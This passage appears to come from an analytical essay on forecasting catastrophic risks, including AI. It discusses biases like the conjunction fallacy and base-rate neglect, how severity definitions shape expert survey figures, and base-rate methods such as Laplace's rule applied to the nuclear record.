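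In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Critics might say the students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. That reading is less natural when people rate each statement separately on a scale, and 82% of another group still rated the feminist bank teller higher. It cannot explain the forecasts, because nobody saw both versions.

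The forecasts show that the two groups' averages can't both be right, but not which is wrong. Students who considered only "a flood" may have forgotten about earthquakes and guessed too low. A story can improve a forecast by drawing attention to a neglected cause, provided the forecaster then raises her estimate for the outcome as a whole. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they warn against relying mainly on scenarios to set a probability, partly because a story follows a single path. The plot of a successful attack is easy to follow, while the many ways it might fail are each unlikely and don't make much of a story. Someone who hears only the plot will tend to overestimate the attack's chance of success.

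### Fear as a sign of danger

A frightened person may take the fear itself as evidence of danger, without thinking of any examples or stories. This can be sensible, as when a driver feels uneasy because she has noticed a change in the engine's sound that she can't yet describe. But people can also frighten themselves just by picturing an outcome. They would picture a city emptied by plague the same way whether the chance of it was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so the fear that comes from the picture can't help them judge which number is right.

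There is some indirect evidence that emotion raises estimates of frequency. In laboratory studies of memory, people usually judge a word to be less frequent when its repetitions come close together. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people judge deaths to be more frequent when they come close together in a single disaster. They suggested that the results differ because a disaster is sensational in a way that a repeated word isn't.

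But there is evidence against any simple rule that fear raises people's probability estimates. Attempts to replicate Vosgerau's work on arousal failed, and in the electric-shock experiments, a threat made people worse at recognising danger. There is better evidence that emotion affects memory, and a mathematical model uses this effect to explain why disasters come to mind so readily.

### Sampling by probability and extremity

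Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, start from the fact that a person making a decision has time to imagine only a few of its possible outcomes. If she imagined each outcome as often as it really occurs, she would nearly always miss a rare disaster. To have even a 50% chance of considering a one-in-a-million accident, she would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes. They argue that a mind with limited time should instead follow the rule

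chance of imagining an outcome ∝ probability × extremity

where ∝ means "is proportional to", and extremity is how far the outcome lies from neutral, whether good or bad.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a disaster, and otherwise leads to an ordinary outcome that is only a hundredth as extreme. The disaster gets a weight of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the ordinary outcome gets 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The disaster's share of what she imagines is therefore

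1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50%

so it fills about half of her thoughts about the action, although it would follow only one time in a hundred.

This can lead to better decisions. Lieder and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which a player has five chances in six of a small thrill and one in six of death. If she imagined outcomes at their true frequencies, she would need to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play. Under the weighted rule, she almost certainly imagines death first and refuses at once.

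If she treats the imagined outcomes as a fair sample, she will wrongly conclude that the disaster in the earlier example has about a 50% chance. To recover the true probability, she has to divide the weight she gives each imagined outcome by its extremity. Out of 199 imagined outcomes, about 100 would be disasters and 99 would be ordinary. Counting each disaster as a hundredth of an outcome gives 1 disaster for every 99 ordinary outcomes, which is the correct probability of 1%.

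Even that correction works only if she imagines a reasonable number of outcomes. If she imagines only two, there is about one chance in four that both will be disasters, and with no ordinary outcome to weigh against them, she will conclude that disaster is certain. Her corrected estimate would average about 26% across all the pairs she might imagine, compared with about 1.4% if she imagined ten outcomes. So a person who has vividly imagined a catastrophe only once or twice is in a poor position to judge how likely it is, even if she knows that extreme events come to mind too often.

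To test the model, Lieder and colleagues asked online participants how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They analysed the answers of 78 people on 37 events. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving home by 52%. The pattern had exceptions. For example, participants rated a major injury or serious illness as highly extreme but did not overestimate its frequency.

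Rarity may explain some of the correlation, because murder is much rarer than moving home, and the students in 1978 overestimated rare causes of death of every kind. Lieder and colleagues also cite experiments by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch, which are better evidence that extremity itself has an effect. Extreme outcomes occurred exactly as often as moderate ones in these experiments, but people remembered the extreme ones more often and overestimated how frequently they had occurred.

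The model also implies that people should overestimate how likely wonderful outcomes are. Harris's experiments on desirability showed no such effect, but participants could see everything they needed in the orchard, so they had little reason to draw on memory.

### Searching for threats and avoiding them

People also look for information on dangers they care about, and this search can leave them with a biased set of cases. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 paper describes a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. He best remembers past patients who attempted it. Nearly all of them were severely depressed, so he concludes that this patient is in danger. He should ask how many severely depressed patients never attempted suicide, but he is least likely to remember them.

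A researcher who collects reports of accidents at biological laboratories is in a similar position, because nobody writes up the years in which nothing escaped. She is right to search, since people responsible for a danger ought to look for signs of it. But she can't tell from these reports how common accidents are unless she also counts the uneventful years.

Others avoid the subject altogether. In an October 2026 blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking hard about the question, because the answer might bring moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that risk. He had once avoided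 Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. He also put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI, but finished it within 24 hours once he had a copy.

Gowers avoided examining the risk, but he doesn't describe persuading himself that it was low. He says that until recently he had only the objections that occur to people when they first consider the subject. Avoiding a subject leaves an estimate unchanged. The arguments he hadn't read might have raised or lowered his, though people who fear what they will find presumably expect their estimates to rise.

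Gowers's reason for looking away also differs from what the electric-shock experiments suggest. The participants could do nothing about the threat, but Gowers avoided the subject because he might have to do something. The stakes also helped bring him back to it. He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be and, with so much at stake, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question.

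### Letting different people write the story and set the number

Since warnings about vividness have done little good, another approach is to have one group write stories about catastrophes and another estimate their probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for catastrophes from advanced AI. An agency writes a detailed account of a disaster, including who acts, in what order and with what result. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how large the losses would be. The agency combines these figures with estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the results, and begins again with a new story.

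The stories are meant to prevent underestimation. People tend to assume that the worst disaster on record is the worst that can happen, as Kates found on the flood plains. An American terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to work through imaginary attacks, including one in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. But insurers report mainly the losses they would face, so the programme doesn't show that underwriters who can estimate the cost of an imaginary disaster can also judge its probability.

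Carpenter and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which the expected yearly loss from each kind of disaster is λ × ξ, where λ is how many times a year it happens on average and ξ is its average loss. An analyst who doesn't read the stories still notices some fraction π of the imagined risks. For each imagined risk, her estimate is (1 − π) × λ × ξ lower than the underwriters'. Suppose the underwriters expect a disaster that kills a million people to happen once in a thousand years, and π is 0.25. They count 1,000 expected deaths a year, while she counts 250. The formula uses the underwriters' figures as the standard, so it measures how far her estimate differs from theirs but can't show that theirs is right.

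The proposal therefore depends on how underwriters react to a horrifying story. Carpenter and colleagues accept that anxious underwriters could cause a false alarm that an analyst who ignored the story would avoid. In their more hopeful case, the writers are anxious and the underwriters are calm. For this case, Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters may misjudge how often a calamity will happen, but that the error shrinks as the calamity gets bigger. They don't test this assumption or explain how the underwriters would correct themselves. They also choose a calamity whose true frequency is close to zero, so scepticism is bound to improve the estimate. If the danger were real, the same scepticism might lead underwriters to dismiss it.

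We can check the assumption using part of the model. When an analyst estimates a frequency λ from T years of records, the typical error is √(λ/T). The table applies this formula to two kinds of disaster, each with 100 years of records.

| | Once in 10 years, 1,000 deaths each time | Once in 1,000 years, 1,000,000 deaths each time |
|---|---|---|
| True expected deaths per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Typical error in events per year | 0.032 | 0.0032 |
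| Typical error as a share of the true frequency | 32% | 316% |
| Typical error in expected deaths per year | 32 | 3,200 |

The error in events per year is smaller for the larger disaster only because that disaster is rarer. The error is ten times as large as a share of the true frequency, and a hundred times as large in expected deaths. The assumption holds only when error is measured in events per year, which is the measure that matters least to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. The frequency of an unprecedented catastrophe is even harder to estimate, because there are no past events to count.

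The psychological evidence doesn't support the assumption either. Lieder and colleagues found that participants overestimated events more as the events became more extreme. Those participants were ordinary members of the public, and underwriters may do better. But the analysts in Istanbul were professionals, and the story about Poland was still vivid to them even though they hadn't written it. They gave it a higher probability than other analysts gave to the break in relations alone.

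Separating the two jobs could still help, since an underwriter has no stake in defending a plot she didn't invent. The agency could also ask her for the probability of the broad outcome before showing her the story. If she then rates the story as more probable than the outcome, at least one of her estimates is wrong.

The agency could also test its underwriters for a severity effect, much as Harris tested his volunteers. It could describe the same accidental factory leak to two groups of them, telling one that a city lies downwind and the other that the land is empty, and see whether the first group consistently rates the leak as more likely.

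## Defining the catastrophe before estimating its probability

Two underwriters who disagree about the chance of a "serious leak" may only disagree about what counts as serious. Before anyone estimates a probability, someone has to specify what kind of outcome counts, how large it must be, what must have caused it, and by when it must happen. A definition won't calm a frightened person, but if she starts out estimating the chance of a harmful accident and ends up picturing the end of the world, she can check the definition to see which one the question was about.

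The deadline alone can greatly change an estimate. In May and June 2026, in its ninth survey wave, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked AI experts how likely it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their median answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Two newspapers that left out the deadline could report the risk as 0.3% and 5%, and both would be quoting the same experts correctly.

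It is harder to specify which causes count. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Six members' answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One assumed that wars fought with AI counted, while another wasn't sure whether wars caused by AI did. Some of that spread may therefore come from different interpretations of the question.

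A forecast can also depend on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 5% if it is rapid. Anyone who quotes the 5% alone leaves out that it assumes rapid progress, which may not happen.

### What "doom" can mean

The word "doom" doesn't specify any of these things. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to clear up confusion about his views by giving separate probabilities for several bad outcomes. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

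| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The outcomes overlap. The 20% combines an 11% chance that most people die because of an AI takeover and a 9% chance that they die for some other reason, such as a more destructive war. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, the same 9% for other mass deaths, and 15% for futures ruined in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano warned that the figures were rough and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

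Any of Christiano's three figures could be taken as his p(doom). Suppose he answers 46% and his listener imagines everyone dead. The listener has attached the probability of the broadest outcome to the most horrifying one. Christiano's figure for most people dying is 20%, and by "most" he meant more than 50%, so his figure for extinction can't be higher than 20%. The listener now believes that extinction is far more likely than Christiano does, even though fear hasn't swayed anyone and no estimate has changed.

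The word "doom" can also mislead in the other direction. A critic who shows that AI is very unlikely to kill most people may conclude that "doom" is very unlikely. But that argument doesn't address the 26% chance, on Christiano's numbers, that the future is ruined while most people are still alive ten years on.

His forecast also took into account the efforts people will make to prevent a takeover. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15%. If nobody made any effort to prevent it, he thought the chance would be more like 50%, though he added that "no effort" is hard to define. An activist might quote the 50% as a warning to show why safety work matters, and a reader might mistake it for his forecast.

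Extinction and existential catastrophe need separate probability estimates. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it can't be the more probable of the two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, which works because its definition of catastrophe includes severe disruption of the global political order as well as millions of deaths. If "catastrophe" means only that 10% of humanity dies, neither category contains the other. A plague could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors to recover completely, while a permanent dictatorship could end humanity's prospects and kill comparatively few people. The definitions guarantee that a worse outcome is no more likely than a milder one only when the worse outcome is a special case of the milder one.

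### Severity ladders

A severity ladder uses that rule as a check. The forecaster keeps the cause and deadline fixed, chooses one measure of harm, and gives a probability for each of several rising thresholds. Every disaster that kills a million people also kills a thousand, so if D is the number of deaths and b is larger than a,

P(D ≥ b) ≤ P(D ≥ a)

Dividing one step by the step below it gives the chance that a disaster which reaches the lower threshold also reaches the higher one:

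P(D ≥ b | D ≥ a) = P(D ≥ b) / P(D ≥ a)

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 6% chance of killing at least a million people by 2050, a 5% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, and a 4% chance of killing everyone. Her answers are consistent, but they imply that a disaster that kills at least a million people has a five-in-six chance of killing at least 800 million, and that one that kills at least 800 million has a four-in-five chance of killing everyone. When someone points this out, she may realise that she was answering a single question, "Will AI cause something terrible?", and subtracting a percentage point each time the death toll rose.

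The forecaster might also be able to defend giving similar probabilities to very different death tolls. If she thinks nearly all the danger comes from an AI that seizes control of the world, she has no reason to expect the deaths to stop at a million. Similar probabilities are suspicious mainly when she is thinking of causes that vary widely in scale, such as accidents, cyberattacks and terrorism. Probabilities that fall steeply as the death toll rises don't prove that she is right either, because someone who sees all the thresholds on one page can make the numbers fall at a plausible rate without working out any of them. Giving each threshold to a different group, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their two floods, prevents this.

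The most severe levels of catastrophe need particularly careful definitions, because very different disasters feel alike. A 2022 forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. A plague that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million people, 16,000 times as many. A forecaster who pictures the plague and records its probability under "extinction" has estimated the probability of an outcome several levels less severe.

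Wave 9 supplies a real ladder, though only with two widely separated steps.

| Outcome by the end of 2050 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2% | not given | not given |

The experts' median probability falls by a factor of 31 from the first outcome to the second, so they are clearly responding to the threshold. This implies that they see roughly a one in thirty chance of a global catastrophe if there is a major AI accident or attack by 2050. The estimate is rough because the ratio of two medians may differ from the typical expert's own ratio.

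The forecasters' reasons are consistent with the larger event being much less likely than the smaller one. They most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which can easily kill 50 people without threatening 800 million. Some also expected a smaller disaster to prompt governments to impose protections, which could make a larger one less likely.

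The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' answer to the second question but not the public's, so readers of its summary can't compare how much each group's estimate fell between the two questions. For the public's estimate to fall as steeply as the experts', its median answer to the second question would have had to be about 1.1%. An answer of 10% would have been a drop of only 3.5 times, and would have suggested that people were reacting to the idea of an AI disaster more than to its size. The public's 35% for the smaller event was much lower than the experts' figure, which shows that the public doesn't simply give a higher number than experts to anything alarming about AI.

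### Why the Delphi study's numbers are so high

Other experts appeared far more worried in a study reported in June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the full account of the MIT FutureTech survey of 24 AI risks mentioned earlier. The survey was a Delphi study of 272 experts, a method in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

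That is about seventy times the 0.3% probability that the Wave 9 experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi experts' task helps explain the difference.

Respondents spread 100 points over five levels of harm for each risk. Adding up the points from the most severe level down gives the probability of harm at least as bad as each level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm receive 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points. The chance of catastrophic harm is then 5%, of at least severe harm 20%, of at least substantial harm 50%, and of at least minor harm 80%. This format prevents respondents from giving a worse outcome a higher probability than a milder one that includes it.

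"Catastrophic" can cover very different harms. MIT FutureTech defined each severity level for ten kinds of harm and told experts to use the highest level that any one kind reached. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, as did a financial loss of $100 billion, a global breakdown of truth and trust, a worldwide loss of privacy, or irreversible authoritarian rule.

An "either/or" threshold of this kind can push up a probability a long way. Suppose an expert thinks that each of the ten kinds of harm has a 2% chance of reaching the top level, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one does so is

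1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

even though she gives a million deaths only 2%. In reality the harms would tend to come together, which would bring the total down, but it would still be higher than the figure for deaths unless the other harms never occurred without them.

The Delphi study's threshold is easier to meet through financial losses than through deaths, while the reverse is true of Wave 9's smaller event. The Delphi study puts a million deaths and $100 billion at the same level, or $100,000 per death. Wave 9 equates 50 deaths with $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's AI-generated forecasts pair 100,000 deaths with $220 billion, or $2.2 million per death. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion every year.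 At $10 billion a year, losses would reach half the new threshold in five years without growing.

Experts noticed the problem. One, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, pointed out that if generative AI put 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 a year out of work for a year, the damage would pass $1 million, even if society as a whole came out ahead. That would count as "substantial" harm. By the same arithmetic, putting two million such workers out of work for a year would count as a catastrophe.

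The table sets the Delphi study's highest figure beside three others.

| Forecast | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, dangerous capabilities only | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or the top level of any of eight other harms | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Wave 9 experts, any AI-driven event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2031 | About 16% |
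| Samotsvety, AI | More than 1 million deaths in one year | Ten years from 2024 | 10% |
| Wave 9 experts, AI catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity dead | By 2030 | 0.3% (median) |

The 16% comes from multiplying the experts' 62% for 2050 by the one-in-four chance they gave of an event by 2031. This assumes the one-in-four chance is conditional on the event happening by 2050. If it isn't, the figure is 25%.

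Definitions can produce a gap this large. The Wave 9 experts' estimate went from 0.3% to about 16%, a factor of more than fifty, when the outcome changed and the deadline moved by a year. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about forecasting tournaments, which counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people, rather than one million. Samotsvety's 10% over ten years is about 5% over five if the risk is spread evenly, also far above 0.3%. But its forecasters were different people, and some were unusually worried, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the threshold.

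The second row of the table is harder to explain. Wave 9 had a threshold of only 50 deaths, used the same financial threshold, and covered every kind of AI-driven event. Yet the Delphi experts gave a nearly as high or higher figure to just one risk out of 24. Harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars might explain the difference, as might small losses that add up over five years without any single event. The published averages don't show how often experts who gave points to "catastrophic" were thinking of a million deaths and how often they were thinking of a surveillance state.

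Some of the difference probably comes from the surveys' methods rather than their definitions. The Delphi figures are means, and the Wave 9 figures are medians. If eighty experts said 1% and twenty said 90%, the mean would be about 19% and the median 1%, and Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Some of those experts had volunteered for the study, and they rated only the risks in their own fields, which may be the ones that worry them most. The format may matter too, since an expert who had no idea and spread 100 points evenly over five boxes would give catastrophe 20%. Someone would have to ask the same experts about deaths alone to learn how much the definition contributed.

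People who read only the headline have less information than that. A press release from the University of Queensland (2026) described at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Readers will probably remember the deaths, though they are only one of the three alternatives. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks, because they never asked for a combined probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, only if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

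### What narrow definitions leave out

Counting only deaths would give forecasters a measurable outcome but leave out much of what people fear from AI. Christiano's breakdown gives AI takeover a 22% probability, and half of that comes from cases where most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI is built. A question about mass death would miss those cases, unless the deaths came later, and would also miss most permanent dystopias. Chin treats gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, as a separate catastrophic risk from sudden loss of control. With gradual loss, there might never be an identifiable day when the threshold was crossed.

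Even as a measure of deaths, a threshold can exclude terrible disasters. A disaster that killed 1% of humanity every year for twenty years would kill nearly a fifth of the population, but only about 5% in any five-year period, so it would not meet Wave 9's threshold. A quicker disaster that killed 9%, or about 720 million people, would not meet it either.

The term "existential catastrophe" is meant to cover outcomes that a death toll misses, but it is very hard to turn into a question with a checkable answer. One attempt counted either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. That definition is precise and removes most of the vagueness in "permanent", but it would leave out a rich, crowded world in which AI systems made every important decision and people could never regain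 control. Such a world is one of the main concerns of many people who worry about AI.

Saeri and colleagues had good reason to use a broad scale, because they wanted to compare 24 risks as different as fraud and autonomous weapons, and no single unit fits them all. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. To estimate how likely a particular outcome is, it is better to ask about each outcome separately, with its own scale of severity. Wave 9 did this with democracy. Experts considered the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies and assumed rapid AI progress. They gave about a 25% chance that the number of authoritarian states in the top ten would rise from two to at least four by 2040, and a 5% chance that it would reach at least five. This scale doesn't count deaths, but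 the probability still falls as the outcome gets worse.

A decision-maker may want the chance that any of the outcomes will happen. Adding up the answers to separate questions could overstate that chance, because it would count twice any takeover that also kills most people. Christiano could add his figures only because his categories didn't overlap: 22% for takeover, with or without mass death, 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for everything else.

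## Finding a base rate for something that has never happened

Once a forecaster has defined the outcome, she can ask how often it has happened before. That frequency, the base rate, gives her a starting point that doesn't depend on how frightening the outcome is. But people often ignore a base rate even when they know it, and the worst catastrophes have never happened.

### When a description replaces the frequency

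In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Each person read five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One described Jack, a careful father of four who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles and has no interest in politics. Another 86 people read the same descriptions but were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

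The second group should have given much higher answers. By Bayes' rule,

odds of engineer = (engineers ÷ lawyers) × (how much better the description fits an engineer)

The last factor is the same for both groups, so the odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. If the first group gave a description a probability of 50%, the second should have given it about 84%, but the actual averages were 50% and 55%.

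People used the frequencies correctly when they had no description, answering 30% and 70%. But when they read about Dick, an able, well-liked married man whose description contained no clue to his job, they ignored the frequencies, and both groups gave a median answer of 50%.

Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested a wider range of problems than earlier studies and found that people fell into two groups, those who almost entirely ignored the base rate and those who almost entirely accounted for it. In a study of 438 students, Obrecht and Chesney (2016), in *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, found that students used base rates more when prompted to think the problem through.

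The engineer experiment suggests why forecasts of catastrophes are prone to base-rate neglect. A forecaster can judge a detailed story about terrorists building a virus by how coherent it is, much as people judged Jack by how well he resembled an engineer. If the event has never happened, there is no obvious frequency to check the story against. The experiment can't show that severity makes the neglect worse, because nobody in it was in danger.

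### Choosing several reference classes

A base rate comes from a reference class, the set of comparable cases in which the forecaster counts. The Good Judgment Project, a team that won four years of forecasting tournaments for US intelligence, trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of the case. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the training, which also warned about base-rate neglect. For a catastrophe, the procedure could go like this:

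1. Choose several reference classes before reading any scenario.
2. Work out a rate from each, over the same period.
3. Write down the lowest and highest rates as well as a central one.
4. List what is different about the present case, and say how far each difference moves the estimate and why.

A forecaster who starts with the scenario may choose a reference class that fits the conclusion she has already reached. Several classes are usually available even for an event that seems unique. When Greece looked likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

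Simple extrapolation from past rates is also hard to beat. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts in Tetlock's earlier research had trouble beating base rates when they forecast changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which was 81 years ago as of late 2026. Dividing zero uses by 81 years gives an annual rate of zero, which can't be right for something that several countries have prepared to do.

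Laplace's rule of succession avoids the zero. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the rule gives its probability in the next trial as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 81 years without a nuclear attack, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without.

Zabell (1989) explains that the rule assumes the trials are independent and that, before any are observed, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The second assumption is often unreasonable. Laplace used his rule to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that anyone who knows how the sun works has no reason to treat all possible frequencies of sunrise as equally likely.

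The rule of three answers a different question, which is how high the true rate could be without making the quiet record very surprising. If the probability is p each year, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

For 81 years, that is 3.7%. If the true annual rate were higher, the chance of 81 years without an event would be less than about 5%. The rule assumes that the years are independent and equally dangerous, and that any event would have been noticed. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no cases of some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for such researchers, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and tells them to check how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Missed events are a serious problem when applying the rule to accidents in secret laboratories,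 but hardly when applying it to nuclear attacks.

The 3.7% is an upper limit and shouldn't become the forecast. Regulators sometimes use the rule to assign a frequency to a side effect that didn't occur in any trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that this can make such side effects look more common than they are. An anxious forecaster can make the same mistake by choosing the highest rate consistent with the record. The record is much less useful for judging how low the rate could be. A true rate of 1.2% would produce 81 years without an event about 37% of the time, and a rate of 0.1% would do so about 92% of the time.

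Laplace's rule has another weakness, because its answer can depend on how the forecaster divides up time. If she treats the whole 81 years as one trial, it gives a one-in-three chance of a nuclear attack in the next 81 years. If she treats each year as a trial and keeps updating as quiet years pass, it gives about 50%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose a formula that avoids this. After T years without an event,

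P(no event in the next t years) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

This gives 1.2% for the next year and 50% for the next 81, whatever the unit of time.

Deciding what to count is harder. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament disagreed about it. Most who discussed the base rate of nuclear catastrophe put it at zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't kill a tenth of humanity. Some counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as separate events. Others excluded both bombings because they happened during a world war. Many looked at close calls, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and some tried to estimate how likely each one had been to end in war. The table applies these approaches to the 81-year record. The number of close calls and their probabilities of ending in war are made up for illustration.

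| What the forecaster counts | Calculation | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks since the 1945 bombings | 1/83 | 1.2% |
| The two bombings as one event | 2/83 | 2.4% |
| The two bombings as two events | 3/83 | 3.6% |
| 20 close calls, each with a 1-in-50 chance of war | (20 × 0.02)/81 | 0.5% |
| 20 close calls, each with a 1-in-10 chance of war | (20 × 0.1)/81 | 2.5% |

Sevilla and Erdil give a reason to prefer the first row to the second. A forecaster who starts the record at the first event because it was the first shouldn't count that event, since the record was bound to contain it. If she starts the record when nuclear weapons became available, a few weeks before the bombings, she should count them. The highest rate in the table is about seven times the lowest, and one team in the tournament reported that its estimates differed "by an order of magnitude, or even more".

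The next step is to adjust the rate for present conditions. Some of the tournament's forecasters thought the war in Ukraine had made the period unusually dangerous, while others suspected that recent news was influencing them too much. A forecaster who doubles the rate because of a war should explain what the war changes, such as how many weapons are on alert or how close opposing forces are. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the probability of nuclear war at about 1.1% a year, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%.

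### Why zero events can mislead about severity

In those 81 years, nuclear weapons have also never killed a tenth of humanity or caused human extinction. Laplace's rule therefore gives all three outcomes the same probability of 1.2% a year, or 47% by the end of 2100. They could be equally likely only if every nuclear attack led to extinction.

The tournament's superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median probability of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 0.074% for extinction, about a fiftieth as much. They had physical reasons for the difference. Killing a tenth of humanity would take a great many weapons aimed at cities, or a severe nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Killing everyone would also mean reaching people in the Southern Hemisphere, the Arctic and remote Pacific islands.

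Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula, like Laplace's, in effect adds an imaginary event to the record. This makes very low rates seem unlikely, so both formulas are poor guides when there is good reason to expect a long wait before the first event. It is sensible to use such a formula for the mildest outcome that has a meaningful record, then estimate how often that outcome would lead to something worse.

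Other forecasts suggest how large that second step might be. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5%, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, or about 0.24% a year. Combined with a 1.2% yearly chance of any nuclear attack, this implies that about one attack in five would kill at least 10 million people. The ratio is only a rough check because the two figures come from different methods, but a forecaster who accepts both should consider whether she finds it plausible.

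### Which reference class for AI?

People disagree much more about extinction from AI, partly because they disagree about which past cases resemble it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that sceptics tend to expect gradual change. The sceptical group still saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over 1,000 years.

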